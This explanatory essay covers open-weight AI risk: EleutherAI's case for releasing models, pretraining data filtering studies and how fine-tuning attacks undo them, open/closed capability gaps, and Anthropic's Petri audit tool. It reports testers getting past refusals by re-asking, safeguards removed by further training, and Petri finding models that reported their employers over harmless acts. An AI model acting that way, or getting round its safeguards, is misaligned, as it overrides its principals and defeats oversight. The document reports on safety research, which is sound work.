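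OpenAI applied both kinds of test to gpt-oss, which had to stay below High and close to existing open models. But since April 2025 its Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw this as part of a race to the bottom, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said it showed that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone" (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, but the clause still allows other companies' releases to loosen the High limit, which previously did not depend on them.

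Governments have not set a limit of their own. The official US safety review of advanced models excludes open-weight ones. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column in the Japanese technology publication クラウド Watch, calls this exception strange.

The problem may soon become urgent. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new closed model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If open models remain four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July, one could match Astra between January and April 2027. Any developer could then publish an equally dangerous model and correctly report that it added almost no risk, because a comparable model would already be public.

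## EleutherAI: publishing models in order to make AI safer

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the weights private, a group of volunteers called EleutherAI set out to build a similar model and give it away. They believed that releasing it would make AI safer. EleutherAI is now a small nonprofit, and much of its recent work deals with a serious objection to this approach, that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

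### From a chat server to a nonprofit

According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. By the end of the year the volunteers had published the Pile, a collection of training text that The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* puts at 825 gigabytes. They then published a series of language models. Stella Biderman, who became executive director, told a US Senate forum that three of these were each the world's largest open-source language model when released. The volunteers had set out to copy GPT-3 but never matched its size. The last of the three models, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

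EleutherAI became a nonprofit in early 2023. Its first funders included Stability AI, which makes image models, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) also lists Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Omidyar Network as funders. Open Philanthropy's AI grants went mainly to work on catastrophic risk, while Omidyar Network later joined Humanity AI, so EleutherAI has had both kinds of funder. It has 15 full- and part-time staff, and the Chronicle puts its annual budget below $3 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution would cover that budget for more than fifty years.

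Foundations often ask Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" She can answer that she turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its nonprofit status. Her refusal is better evidence than a promise, though it left the group unable to compete with companies that train the largest models.

Stability AI and Hugging Face both had a commercial interest in open models. Their funding could make it awkward for EleutherAI to conclude that publishing weights is a mistake, though it gives the group no reason to judge a particular closed model leniently.

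### Why publish a language model?

*Why Release a Large Language Model* dates from when EleutherAI still hoped to match GPT-3. Its main argument is that some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. Paying customers see only a model's answers, but interpretability researchers need to examine the calculations that produce them. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. EleutherAI thought the first transformative AI might be a much bigger version of GPT-3's design, in which case lessons from models like GPT-3 might carry over. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so researchers could study models of that size before anyone built truly dangerous ones.

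EleutherAI also thought that keeping its own model private would achieve little. It estimated that OpenAI had already done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple design worked if the model was big enough. Several well-funded companies and institutes were already building their own versions. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. On disinformation, it compared language models to Photoshop, which society had not banned, and argued that hiding the models would not protect people from faked text.

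The research argument is persuasive, but it depends on another developer having already deployed a similar model. EleutherAI could call a model like GPT-3 safe to publish because OpenAI's customers had already used one. The leading developer can't say this about a model more capable than any before it. EleutherAI accepted the point and said it would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI gave no rule for the sizes in between.

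The claim that secrecy is futile is an early form of the added-risk test that OpenAI later applied to gpt-oss. It has the same weakness, because each developer can make it in turn. Even EleutherAI's founders did not treat openness as a rule for everyone. Leahy later founded Conjecture, an alignment company whose default was not to publish its models.

### What a developer cannot undo

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

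The developer of an open model also gives up the controls that OpenAI kept over GPT-3, such as banning users. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model and train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Some models rarely refuse even without further training. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the hacking tasks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

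The clearest documented misuse is making synthetic child sexual abuse material, for which modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools. This does not fit EleutherAI's expectation that the most dangerous 1% would do nearly all the damage, because most people who use these tools could not have trained an image model. EleutherAI lists Stable Diffusion, an open image model, among the projects its members contributed to, although other organisations built and released it.

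The evidence on text models is more limited. People have published thousands of versions without safeguards, and researchers have found some trained specifically for malicious tasks. But the number of such models does not measure the harm they cause, because many users have harmless reasons for disliking refusals.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that open weights let researchers around the world address flaws in models, but warned that nobody can withdraw every copy once the weights are released.

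### Pythia

EleutherAI trained large models because researchers could not otherwise get hands-on access to them. Once other organisations began publishing their own, EleutherAI felt free to concentrate on the research it had wanted the models for.

EleutherAI's best-known project of this kind is Pythia, a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Pythia* (2023) describes them as a resource for studying how models change during training and as they get larger. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, and published the text, the order and 154 versions of each model saved at different points in training. Researchers who notice a behaviour in a finished model can therefore find out roughly when it appeared and what text the model was being trained on at the time.

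One of the first experiments with Pythia was about gender bias. The researchers took partly trained models, changed most of the masculine pronouns in the remaining training text to feminine ones, and then finished training them. The resulting models showed less bias on a test of gender stereotypes. The researchers could attribute this to the pronouns because they had kept the rest of the training the same.

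Another experiment tested whether models are more likely to memorise text from early or late in training. The order made little difference, so a developer can't protect private details by moving them to the beginning of training. A third experiment found that, nearly halfway through training, the larger models' accuracy on some questions began to depend on how often the relevant words appeared in the training text.

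A customer of a closed model could not have done any of this. Most open-weight models would not have been enough either, because their developers publish neither the full training text nor the intermediate versions. One exception is a Swiss public consortium, which according to Mozilla released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

Pythia's main limitation is that its models are small and date from 2023. They can help researchers explain how a model memorises text or acquires a stereotype, but they are far too weak to show how a capable agent might deceive its developers. Studying that requires much stronger models, such as DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent groups do safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best. Open models therefore tend to become more dangerous as they become more useful for research.

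EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 papers. These totals show that people use its work, but not how much safer that has made AI. Its datasets and training software can also help people who only want to build better models.

### Deep Ignorance

If users can remove any safeguard added after training, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for EleutherAI and AISI in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data.

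The researchers first searched every document for words from a list of biological terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest. Running this small model took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second step and removed every document the word search had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

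The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers tested them with public multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' general knowledge or reasoning.

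Next, the researchers acted as attackers and trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models held out for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This was the best result anyone had reported, but the attack was still tiny compared with the original training:

305 million / 550 billion = 0.06%

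O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text than paying for computers, since the questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later calculated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had the text. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the text is to collect, which nobody has measured for truly dangerous material.

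O'Brien and colleagues also describe other weaknesses:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such material, helped with this. But no combination of defences survived when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied documents.
- The models were all one size and weaker than other open models of that size, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to make a weapon.
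- A cleverer attack might work faster.
- Filtering seems to do little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as producing abusive text.

Adding false information about biology to the training text did not help either, and sometimes improved the models' scores. EleutherAI published the code and the models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents removed from the training text.

### Later tests of filtering

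Rathi and Radford (2026) have since made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless article may contain a few unwanted sentences. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced its knowledge to that of an unfiltered model trained with a 30th of the computing power. Both methods worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable open models are hundreds of times larger than these.

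Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. Some people had worried that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject would not recognise when to refuse.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of that text. They then tested an attack that trained the model further on medical text. With about a billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens to match a model trained on unfiltered data on medical articles, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the amount used to train the model originally. The text for the attack came from the Common Pile, another of EleutherAI's open datasets.

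Other results are less favourable. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict the properties of proteins. The models became worse on viral proteins and stayed about as good on the rest, but restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) were able to test the *Deep Ignorance* models because EleutherAI had published them. In a small experiment, reported in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse.

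*Open Technical Problems* lists further mixed results, including a failed attempt at filtering for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It is less clear whether filtering could limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Hacking is also the fastest-growing danger from open models.

Together, these studies suggest that developers should filter training data, since filtering takes little compute and makes misuse somewhat harder. They do not show that filtering makes it safe to publish a model that a developer would otherwise consider too dangerous.

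### How far behind are open models?

The time between a closed model and an equally capable open one matters because defenders can use it to prepare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

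The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can prepare their models for questions they have already seen. The table also includes the estimates for cyber tasks from AISI in July and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October.

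| Measured by | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General, average | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

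A few months can make a big difference in a model's abilities. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K3, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test of 41 tasks, it never gained the most serious kind of control over its target, while the best models did so in about 20 tasks.

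Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights even though the model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies, but many small organisations are not well protected.

The gap between closed and open models has shrunk a great deal since EleutherAI first made its case. GPT-NeoX-20B came out more than a year and a half after GPT-3 and was still much smaller. A developer that relies on finding the dangers in closed models first now has a few months to notice them. EleutherAI can do little about this directly, because companies with far more money publish the leading open models. Its best chance of reducing the risk is to develop safeguards that those companies will adopt, and filtering at least costs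 them little.

### Where safety organisations disagree

EleutherAI believes that a handful of companies should not decide the future of AI alone, and that independent researchers must be able to study powerful models. MIRI took nearly the opposite view of its own work and kept even its theoretical research private. Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts open weights for models without dangerous capabilities. AISI takes a position in between. Some of its research requires model weights, but it warns that publishing a model with strong hacking skills creates a permanent risk.

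The disagreement is narrower than it may appear. *Open Technical Problems*, which has co-authors from AISI, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and Hugging Face, lists 16 problems that need work. It suggests, among other things, staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. The paper also calls for developers to be more open about their methods and tests, which would help outsiders judge the safeguards of closed models too.

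People still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before the research benefits no longer justify releasing it. EleutherAI has never published a model near that point, so its record doesn't show where it lies.

### Bias and other present harms

Open models are easier to defend when the concern is present harms. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy warned that products would reproduce the biases of models like GPT-3 unless more people investigated those biases, and he hoped open models would let academics do so. Biderman similarly objected to OpenAI's decision on GPT-3 because she did not want a model's developers "to control who can do what studies".

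Someone auditing a closed model for discrimination can send it thousands of job applications and compare the replies, but nobody can repeat the audit once the company changes or withdraws the model. An open model stays the same, and if its training data is also public, as Pythia's is, researchers can also look for the source of a bias and test a remedy.

Open models can also serve people whom companies overlook. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster works under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them.

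However, open models such as Pythia are better for learning how bias arises than for checking the products that affect most people. If a job applicant is rejected, an audit of Pythia cannot show whether the employer's software was biased. That software may well run on a closed model, which an auditor could test only with the company's permission or a legal right to do so.

### Anthropic's open tools

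Some safety organisations publish their tools but not their most capable models. AISI publishes Inspect, and Anthropic publishes several programs for examining AI systems, including Petri, which it released as open source in October 2025. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation to explore, and an AI model plays the users and simulates the tools that the tested model can use. Another model then reads the conversations and scores them for signs of deception and other bad behaviour.

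Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models, using 111 situations. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Finding such behaviour by hand would have taken much longer. Petri needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on closed models as well as open ones.

Publishing Petri, like publishing Inspect, is much less risky than publishing weights. It also suits Anthropic's business, because other people can improve the tool while the company keeps selling access to its models. But outsiders can study only what the company gives them access to.

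| What outsiders get | What they can study |
|---|---|
| Testing tools and paid access | A model's replies, for as long as the company allows it |
| Weights | The model's internal workings, and how further training changes it |
| Weights, training data and intermediate versions | How training produced the model's behaviour |

In May 2025 Anthropic also published software for circuit tracing, which maps some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Anthropic released it for use on small open-weight models from Google and Meta. Anthropic's customers cannot use it on Claude because the software needs the model's weights, which Anthropic has not released.
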